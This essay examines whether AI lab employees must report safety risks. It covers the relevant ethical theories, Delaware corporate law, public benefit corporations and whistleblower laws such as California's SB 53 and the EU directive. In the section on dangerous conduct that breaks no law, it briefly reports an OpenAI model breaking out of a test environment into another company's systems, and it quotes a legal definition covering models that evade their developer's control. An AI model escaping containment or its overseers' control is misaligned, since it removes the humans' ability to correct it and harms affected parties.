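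Davis would require her to go to the regulator. De George probably would too, but her evidence may not meet his standard. She can prove that the team cut the tests short but not that the model is dangerous, because the missing 310 hours of testing might have turned up nothing. De George's theory would therefore require her to report only if a reasonable observer would count an undertested model of this kind as a serious threat in itself. Davis's theory requires only a serious wrong, and a false safety report is a serious wrong even if the model turns out to be safe.

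Small changes to the story make the two theories disagree.

| Change to the story | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| The model is already public and nobody can recall it | Permitted but not required, because disclosure would come too late | Required, if her work still supports the false report |
| She works on billing and saw the logs by chance | Required, if disclosure would probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost | Not required, because her work doesn't contribute to the wrong |
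| Outside experts ran the missing tests and the model passed | Not justified, because no serious harm threatens | Required, if the false report is still a serious wrong |

De George seems right about the billing engineer, since anyone who could prevent a disaster with little sacrifice ought to do so, whatever their job. *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, would narrow the gap between his view and Davis's by arguing that silence can amount to complicity. Davis's theory works better when the harm is uncertain or past, as it often will be with AI. But it covers only current insiders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves out Edward Snowden. The theory also lets a researcher escape the duty to disclose by resigning first.

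### Many hands

The hypothetical engineer knows an unusual amount. More often, one person shortens the schedule, another writes the safety report from the original plan, and an executive reads the report and approves the release. Each can truthfully say that somebody else made the decision or had the missing information. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. He held individuals responsible for what they contributed to if they knew or should have known about it, and rejected both blaming only the person at the top and spreading the blame over the whole organisation.

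AI staff pass responsibility to others. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners. Many looked to policymakers and organisations to decide what was ethical. They were also sure that their own organisations upheld ethical guidelines, though they couldn't describe those guidelines. If lawmakers in turn depend on companies to tell them the risks, possibly nobody decides what is ethical.

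Dividing the harm among the contributors doesn't make it negligible either. The early release described earlier had an expected social cost of $100 billion, which is $100 million each if split equally among 1,000 contributors. Nobody could treat a personal decision with that expected cost as trivial. An equal split is crude, since one approver might have stopped the release and most of the others could not. But the "should have known" standard gives even a minor contributor something to do. For example, the person writing the safety report can ask to see the logs.

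### "Someone else would do it"

Employees who have doubts about their work often say that a replacement would do the same thing. Suppose an engineer's work would bring a dangerous project forward by ten weeks over the next year. If the engineer quit, the company would need three months to find a replacement, who would be 80% as productive. Over the remaining nine months, the replacement would bring the project forward by six weeks, so the engineer's departure would delay it by four. The excuse is partly right, because quitting wouldn't delay the project by the full ten weeks, but it is wrong to treat the delay as zero.

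The replacement may also be less careful. Suppose managers will propose one release with badly shortened tests, and the engineer has a 20% chance of stopping it, while the replacement has a 5% chance. Quitting then raises the chance that the release goes ahead from 80% to 95%. If the release carries $100 billion of expected harm, quitting adds $15 billion of expected harm, which could easily outweigh a four-week delay. But if the engineer's real chance of stopping it is only 6%, the added harm falls to $1 billion. The case for staying depends heavily on how much influence people think they have, and they have strong incentives to overestimate it.

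More skilled people are also harder to replace. A lab wouldn't pay someone millions of dollars a year if it could replace them next week, so the best-paid researchers are the least entitled to the excuse that someone else would do the work. That excuse also addresses only the consequences of refusing. Davis's test is whether a professional contributes to the wrong, and having a possible replacement doesn't make them less complicit, just as a getaway driver is no less complicit because the gang knew another driver.

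### Staying or leaving

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel caught between stopping their work, which lets less conscientious people take their places, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm.

The case for staying is that employees can influence what their companies do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He argued, while saying he was uncertain, that helping to specify the character of its model Claude might be the most useful work available to him, even though he took the risk of catastrophe seriously and supported restraint on AI capabilities. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also treats such jobs as an important option for reducing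 catastrophic risk, but warns that their impact is hard to assess and that some may do harm.

Critics doubt that safety staff have real influence over their labs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Managers can also reassign safety staff and dismiss them if they refuse. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* proposes judging labs and people by whether they can notice that their efforts are failing and stop. It argues that every major lab fails this test and that most people who join one will fail it too.

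*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives some support to this worry. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and came to doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. Staff who thought Anthropic more responsible than its rivals had an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which made compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with costly decisions, including delaying its next frontier training run and moving many researchers to safety work, so careful people inside a lab are not necessarily powerless. Former employees can also rationalise, to defend their decision to leave.

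Leaving can make a warning more believable, because someone who gives up pay and shares has less to gain from exaggerating. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's posts after he resigned from Anthropic. Employees who criticise their current employer also take a risk. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thinks such support from current employees set this resignation apart from earlier ones.

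When careful people leave, the lab loses critics, as Hirschman warned, but the public may still benefit from their skills. Benton went to METR to show that outside checks on labs are possible. Others had lost hope of influencing their companies. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, they had known about the risks when they joined but lost trust in leaders who listened, promised changes and then didn't make them.

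Since people inside a lab may not notice their own judgement shifting, it helps if they decide in advance what would make them leave and tell a friend outside the lab. Money can also affect their judgement. Carlsmith planned to keep his finances comfortable even if he left or Anthropic's shares lost value. A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Refusing equity would reduce this conflict of interest, but few employees are likely to do so.

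### Loyalty, secrecy and unelected engineers

Many business ethicists think employees owe their company some loyalty, so whistleblowing needs a justification. Others see employment as an exchange of money for labour, which creates no such duty. The hypothetical engineer doesn't need to settle this. Even if she owes her company loyalty, that is a reason to raise the problem internally first, as De George asks, but it can't oblige her to help deceive the public about a weapons risk.

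Confidentiality deserves more weight, because secrecy sometimes protects the public. An engineer who published the prompts that drew dangerous answers from a model might help someone build a weapon. The NSPE forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". That exception covers the code's rule about notifying authorities. An engineer can tell a regulator that 310 hours of testing are missing without revealing how the model works. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reporting within an organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public through the media, and finds that the last raises the most ethical questions.

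It is harder to justify engineers overruling managers, let alone elected governments. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if the whistleblower acts within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. On this reasoning, telling a regulator about missing tests is easy to defend because the regulator still makes the decision, while secretly altering a model to fail on a lawful military task is harder to defend because the engineer makes the decision for everyone.

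Open refusal lies between these cases. If one engineer declines to work on a weapon, the government is still free to find another supplier. If the few hundred people able to build a system all refuse, this unelected group has something close to a veto over public policy. Their expertise gives them authority on whether the system is reliable, but much less on whether their country should have it.

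### Senior staff, junior staff and contractors

Senior people usually know more and can change more. A research director may see the test results, the launch plan and the safety report, and may have to approve the release. Regulators and journalists are also more likely to listen to a director than to a new hire. Senior people have more money at stake, but a director whose shares fall from $100 million to $50 million is still rich. A new engineer might lose their first shares and, if their work visa is tied to the job, the right to stay in the country. De George's "reasonable cost" should depend on hardship rather than on the amount of money lost.

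Contractors usually have the weakest duty. A data labeller may not know which model the data will train, has little access to internal channels, and can lose the work without formal dismissal. Ryan and colleagues recommend ethics ombudsmen and trustworthy whistleblowing organisations, which would make it less risky for such people to raise concerns.

Junior staff still sometimes know the decisive fact, because they run the tests. The NSPE lets one engineer take responsibility for coordinating a whole project only if the engineers who prepared each technical part sign for that part. An AI lab could divide responsibility the same way. A junior tester who finds that the tests were too short may then do enough by refusing to sign and telling the director why, after which the director can no longer claim not to know.

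## What company law requires and who can enforce it

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and its judges distinguish between what directors ought to do and how closely a court will check. The duty itself favours shareholders, and employees who ask a board to hold back a dangerous model may hear that it requires directors to maximise profit. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, restated that directors of an ordinary company must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. But courts check so lightly that directors who can give a business reason for spending money on safety face little legal risk.

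Directors' duty also covers only the value of their own company, so they needn't consider losses that the company causes to its shareholders' other investments. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Delaware judge dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that directors had to take such losses into account.

### Ford, craigslist and the business judgment rule

The classic authority for a duty to maximise profit is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Ford Motor had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds, but Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped paying special dividends. He also planned to double the plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which gave up at least $48 million a year. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the business. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued. The judges wrote that a business corporation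 exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and upheld the trial court's order to pay a $19.3 million dividend.

Rhee (2023) calls the famous line about profit gratuitous. The same judges refused to stop Ford's expansion and left him free to set his prices, saying they were "not business experts". He lost on the dividend, after talking as if the company had made too much money and shareholders should take whatever he chose to give them.

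The Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with a similar attitude in eBay v. Newmark (2010). The two men who controlled craigslist ran it largely as a public service. When eBay, a minority shareholder, began to compete with them, they adopted a "poison pill" that effectively prevented eBay from selling its stake in one block. They said the pill would protect craigslist's culture after their deaths. The judge struck the pill down because they had accepted millions of dollars from eBay and then openly declined to maximise the company's value. But he didn't order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements. He also wrote that courts would not question rational judgements that higher pay, charitable gifts or a particular culture would eventually benefit stockholders.

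This deference is called the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it leaves their decision alone if the decision had any rational business purpose. A stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair. Carelessness matters only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages even for gross negligence.

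The directors of an ordinary AI company can legally spend billions on safety if they believe a disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke regulators. An executive who tells staff that the law forbids a costly delay is nearly always wrong.

### Delaware's public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Delaware created the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, and they work as follows:

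1. Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Reducing a harm counts.
2. Under section 365(a), directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the named benefit.
3. Section 365(b) protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.
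4. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the affected people or the intended beneficiaries, so members of the public can't sue over the balance.
5. Under section 366, the company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders.
6. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less.

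The statute does not set weights for the three interests, so a board can put safety far above profit or consider it only slightly, and either choice may be lawful. Owning shares does not by itself make a director "interested", so a director with $1 billion of stock can vote to release a model early and still have the protection of section 365(b).

In 2020 Delaware strengthened directors' protection and repealed the rule that a company needed a two-thirds vote to become or stop being a benefit corporation. A simple majority of shares is now enough unless the charter requires more. The state has not made any public official responsible for enforcement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission.

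Stockholders need a much larger holding to bring a balancing suit at a private benefit corporation than at a listed one. Ordinary stockholder suits have no minimum holding, according to the law casebook H2O. In a private benefit corporation worth $500 billion, stockholders would together need $10 billion of shares to bring a balancing suit. After a listing they would need $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Many frontier lab employees could meet that threshold by themselves. An employee's unexercised options wouldn't count, and a plaintiff suing on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision.

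Investors who meet the threshold can still lose, as *Drakes Landing* shows. MPower, a benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that would raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Investors with almost 30% of the shares sued, and Cook dismissed the case before trial. The investors had conceded that the directors were disinterested and complained only that the search for a better deal was inadequate. That complaint concerned the stockholders' money, one of the three interests, and they had alleged nothing about how the directors informed themselves about the other two.

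Cook also held that directors of a benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, don't have to seek the highest price when they sell control. The board of an AI company that is a benefit corporation could therefore choose a careful buyer over a reckless one that offered more. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. This could make directors think harder about the public, or it could improve only their record-keeping.

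### Nonprofit control and state attorneys general

A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company, as one does at OpenAI. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, stressed that the directors of a benefit corporation, by contrast, have no duty to put the mission above everything else.

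The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue its directors, so a state attorney general acts for them. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorneys general can investigate and ask a court to block a transaction or remove directors, without owning shares or proving a financial loss. They can also negotiate conditions. According to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, before Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, she obtained a commitment that only the nonprofit could appoint and remove the business's directors.

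This power depends on the willingness of one official, the attorney general, who has many other cases, a limited staff and usually an election to win. Private plaintiffs are a poor substitute. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI failed before a jury in May 2026 on procedural grounds (Escobar, 2026, *How Mission-Driven Corporations Are Reshaping Corporate Governance*). Gadinis (2026) calls nonprofit control of a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars "untested machinery". The charitable duty also falls on the nonprofit's directors. If the business is a benefit corporation, its own directors still have to balance profit against the mission, though the nonprofit may be able to replace them.

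### The duty to oversee legal compliance

Whatever form a company takes, its directors have to make a good-faith effort to see that it obeys the law. This duty is named after the Caremark case of 1996, which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under the test that Delaware's supreme court later adopted, directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either failure is bad faith, so the charter can't excuse them from damages, but such claims rarely succeed.

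Some of the successful stockholder suits against directors have been about safety. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, Delaware's supreme court allowed a stockholder suit to proceed in 2019 because the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

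Food and aviation have detailed safety laws, but AI has few. An AI company's directors could be liable if they knew it was hiding safety incidents that California requires it to report. If a dangerous activity is legal, courts usually treat it as a business risk, which directors are free to take. The oversight duty therefore covers AI safety mainly where legislators have already passed laws, and each new safety law gives directors more to monitor.

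Employees can't bring these cases, but an engineer's written warning, once it reaches the board, is evidence that the directors knew about the problem. Any damages go to the company, and the people who were harmed get nothing. If the company made money by breaking the rules, there may be little loss for a stockholder to recover.

### A delay and a release under three legal forms

Suppose the safety team at a Delaware company worth $500 billion warns that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. The board could delay the model, which would cost the company $5 billion, or release it despite the warning. No court has decided a case quite like either, so the chances in the table are estimates.

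| Legal form | Board delays at a cost of $5 billion | Board releases despite the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Any stockholder could sue for neglect of the company's value, with very little chance if the board had a business reason | Any stockholder could sue for failed oversight, with little chance unless the release broke a law |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders above the threshold could sue over the balance, with almost no chance | Stockholders above the threshold could sue over the balance, with little chance if the board studied the risk; any stockholder could bring an oversight claim |
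| Benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Outside investors above the threshold could sue over the balance, with almost no chance | Stockholders could bring the same claims as in other benefit corporations; an attorney general could also sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its purpose, with a moderate chance if the evidence was strong |

The delay might be a bad bargain for shareholders. If releasing the model carried the 0.5% chance of disaster used earlier, their expected loss would be $2.5 billion, or half the cost of waiting. A court would ask whether informed, disinterested directors had a rational reason to wait, such as fear of destroying a $500 billion company. It wouldn't weigh the expected loss against the cost of waiting.

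The legal form matters more if the directors write in their minutes that the delay will hurt shareholders and that they are choosing it for humanity's sake. A shareholder in an ordinary company could make a serious argument by citing those minutes alongside eBay v. Newmark, but the directors of a benefit corporation could safely write the same thing.

If the board releases the model, the outcome of a balancing suit depends on what the directors did beforehand. Directors who never opened the safety report would have trouble showing they were informed. If the directors read it, questioned the safety team and released the model anyway, section 365(b) would probably protect them. An attorney general has a better claim against the nonprofit's directors because the nonprofit's purpose isn't profit, but courts also give charity directors considerable room for judgement.

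Employees cannot bring any of these claims simply as employees, but those who own shares can sue as stockholders. People injured by the model would have to rely on ordinary liability law. Outside investors with enough votes can also replace directors who delay too often, without a lawsuit and whether or not the delay was lawful.

### Are benefit charters cosmetic?

Many scholars doubt that these charters restrain AI companies. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* argues that purposes such as benefiting all of humanity are vague enough to justify almost anything. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025, David Yosifon described the benefit corporation as director primacy "taken to the hilt", because directors gain freedom from shareholders without becoming answerable to anyone else. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026; abstract reprinted on LexBlog)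 contends that OpenAI reversed the form's purpose, since the protection Delaware designed for directors who give up profit for a mission also covers directors who abandon the mission to make money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that limiting shareholders' power doesn't stop an AI company from drifting towards profit, because "superstakeholders", such as staff paid in equity, still have large claims on its future profits. If a charter relies on employees to defend the company's mission, they may therefore lose millions by doing so.

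Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar, defended the form to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) as "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond shareholder gains. *Drakes Landing* supports a modest version of this view, since it confirms that a board can put the public ahead of the best price if it wants to, but it does not help anyone force an unwilling board to do so.

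Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about boards with too much freedom from investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the brand's Israeli licensee would stop selling its ice cream. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling indefinitely. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their aim. One ice cream company is thin evidence about AI, and the arrangement had lasted two decades without a public conflict, but the case shows that a board can sincerely put its mission first and still serve it badly.

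Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues for relying heavily on outside regulation in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, because shareholders in harmful industries have often recovered their investment and more while the public was left with the damage. He would initially make companies pay for harm from their AI even without proof of fault, and would pursue the owners behind thinly funded subsidiaries.

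A company can also write a stronger charter than Delaware requires. It can name a precise benefit, such as keeping models that fail a specified test off the market. It can commit itself to public reports and outside certification, and it can make failure to balance the three interests count as disloyalty, so that directors who didn't inform themselves could be liable for damages. Employees could ask for any of these terms, but the board would have to propose the change and stockholders would have to approve it. Only stockholders could then sue if the directors ignored it.

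## Legal protection for employees who report AI risks

An engineer's written warning can prove that directors knew about a danger, but the engineer risks retaliation by writing it. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so employees who report a risk depend on specific laws to protect them.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Most of those statutes protect only reports of illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that US government employees may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector workers generally have to point to a particular kind of wrongdoing. Much dangerous AI work isn't illegal. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sayidali and colleagues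 think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The AI lab staff who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 also complained that whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts.

A few states protect people who report a company's dangerous conduct, even if that conduct is legal. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that a company's practice seriously endangers public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to alert the company before going to a public body. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, doesn't address whistleblowers, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

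### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strongest protection is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, because a model:

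- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A danger that threatened 40 people wouldn't meet the definition. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't help an employee who objects to a lawful military use.

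The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a risk role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This will make it harder for directors sued over their duty of oversight to claim that nobody told them.

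An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

Other staff have some protection too. METR (2026) points out that an older California law covers any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government or to a suitable person in the company. SB 53 bars frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from breaking their own published safety frameworks. The hypothetical engineer whose company falsely described its shortened tests as complete could probably rely on the older law even if she worked on billing. If the company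 had reported the cut honestly and never promised the tests, California would protect only staff with risk duties, and only if the danger was catastrophic.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late negotiations with industry narrowed who qualifies for protection, although a state expert panel had advised covering contractors and third parties. Illinois will have similar rules for AI companies from January 2027. Its new law also bans retaliation for reporting a violation but doesn't specify who may receive the report, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

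### The European Union's approach

The EU has narrowed the gap differently, by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered reports that a company has broken the Act. In a guide to the directive, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of these models has inadequate cybersecurity. The employee needs reasonable grounds for the report but doesn't have to be right.

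The directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, in either order. They can go public if neither takes appropriate action, usually within three months, or straight away if the danger is imminent or they have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting to an authority. If a company then punishes them, it has to prove that the punishment was unrelated to the report.

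The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports in any EU language through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

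The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns in its guide to the tool that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract could send a report but couldn't rely on the directive if her employer found out. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. That is a serious gap, because a model can do harm before its release.

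### Federal rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding people from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break the rule with a confidentiality agreement that might discourage such contact, even if nobody stayed silent because of it. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar rule for AI, since a contract can frighten employees even when a court would never enforce it. The SEC's rule helps with AI safety only where the danger is also a securities matter, for instance when a company has misled investors about its testing.

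Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither had become law by late August 2026, and no later enactment is known.

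The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Under the U.S. Senate text, they could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could tell a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay and damages. The company couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

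Gitau and colleagues support the bill but would drop the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. Under that wording, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since the states have acted faster than Congress, and to protect employees who refuse to break the law.

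Double back pay may not be enough either. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer out of work for a year would get about $557,000 if the court doubled only salary, and about $1.1 million if it doubled equity too. Courts haven't settled whether equity counts as back pay, and unvested shares from earlier years could be worth far more than either sum. The bill also does nothing for engineers whose work visas depend on their jobs.

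The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft, has its own whistleblower terms. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require audits and incident reports, but the summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) doesn't mention whistleblowers.

### One danger, four possible recipients

Suppose the engineer's company never promised to run the biological weapons tests and honestly reports that it cut them. She reasonably believes that the model could help someone kill thousands of people, and assessing that risk is part of her job. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she worked where it applied. Courts have not yet tested most of these answers.

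| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside safety evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if she goes to the state attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to alert the company | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if she has reason to think the missing tests break the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear, unless the company uses the evaluator as its reporting channel | Only if official channels fail, the danger is imminent or reporting to an authority is too risky |
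| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Only the SEC, and only about a possible securities violation | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

These laws give employees little or no protection for consulting an outside evaluator, who may understand their evidence better than a regulator would. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over staff whom OpenAI dismissed after they had contact with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said the staff had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the staff denied sharing anything confidential.

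### Contractors, evaluators and confidential information

Evaluators also need protection when they discover a problem, such as a lab publishing only its favourable test results. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work for a separate organisation that the lab doesn't pay, so the federal bill wouldn't treat the lab as their employer. They suggest protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This has become more urgent since September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, according to *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026).

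Earlier law shows how much such definitions matter. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported shareholder fraud. Two senators complained, according to Gitau and colleagues, that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covered contractors' employees.

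A whistleblower may also need confidential documents to prove the danger. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, the EU directive protects whistleblowers from liability for obtaining information unless the way they got it was itself a crime. They can also defend themselves against a trade secrets claim if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An engineer could therefore pass on test logs she was allowed to read, but she would have no such protection if she had hacked a colleague's account to get them.

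### Company policies and use of the laws so far

The companies' own policies matter most for reports that no statute covers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only one of seven AI developers, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Since then SB 53 has required internal channels for some staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice. METR says the code commits them to tell staff about their whistleblower policies every year and not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

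A good written policy does little if staff don't know about it. One American insider at a frontier lab told AIWI that they weren't well informed about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Preliminary results from the same project suggested that very few insiders trusted the government to act on reports quickly and knowledgeably. People who answer a whistleblower group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues, so this is weak evidence about AI staff in general. AIWI proposes a test requiring a company to show that 90% of a random sample of employees can correctly answer 80% of questions about their reporting options.

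There are no publicly known retaliation cases under SB 53, or under the EU directive over a report about the AI Act. Both sets of protections are less than a year old, and California keeps employees' reports out of its public records, so employees may be using these laws without outsiders knowing. From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year.

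### The case against wide protection

Companies have legitimate secrets, since a competitor could save months of work by learning how a lab trained its model, and some leaks would also help criminals. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that secure government channels reduce the risk of leaks to competitors while giving officials information they can act on. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a much weaker reason to limit who may make one, because a contractor's report to the attorney general is no more likely to leak than an employee's.

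Employees can also be wrong about a danger. A regulator with technical staff can check their reports privately, whereas newspaper stories based on mistaken reports would damage companies and colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Few governments have enough staff who can assess a frontier model, so protecting more reports without hiring more such staff might produce a backlog.

Some employees will file reports for strategic reasons. For example, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety complaint to make dismissal harder. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, which would make this more tempting. The employer could rebut the presumption with records of poor work from before the report, but an honest manager might still hesitate to dismiss the employee.

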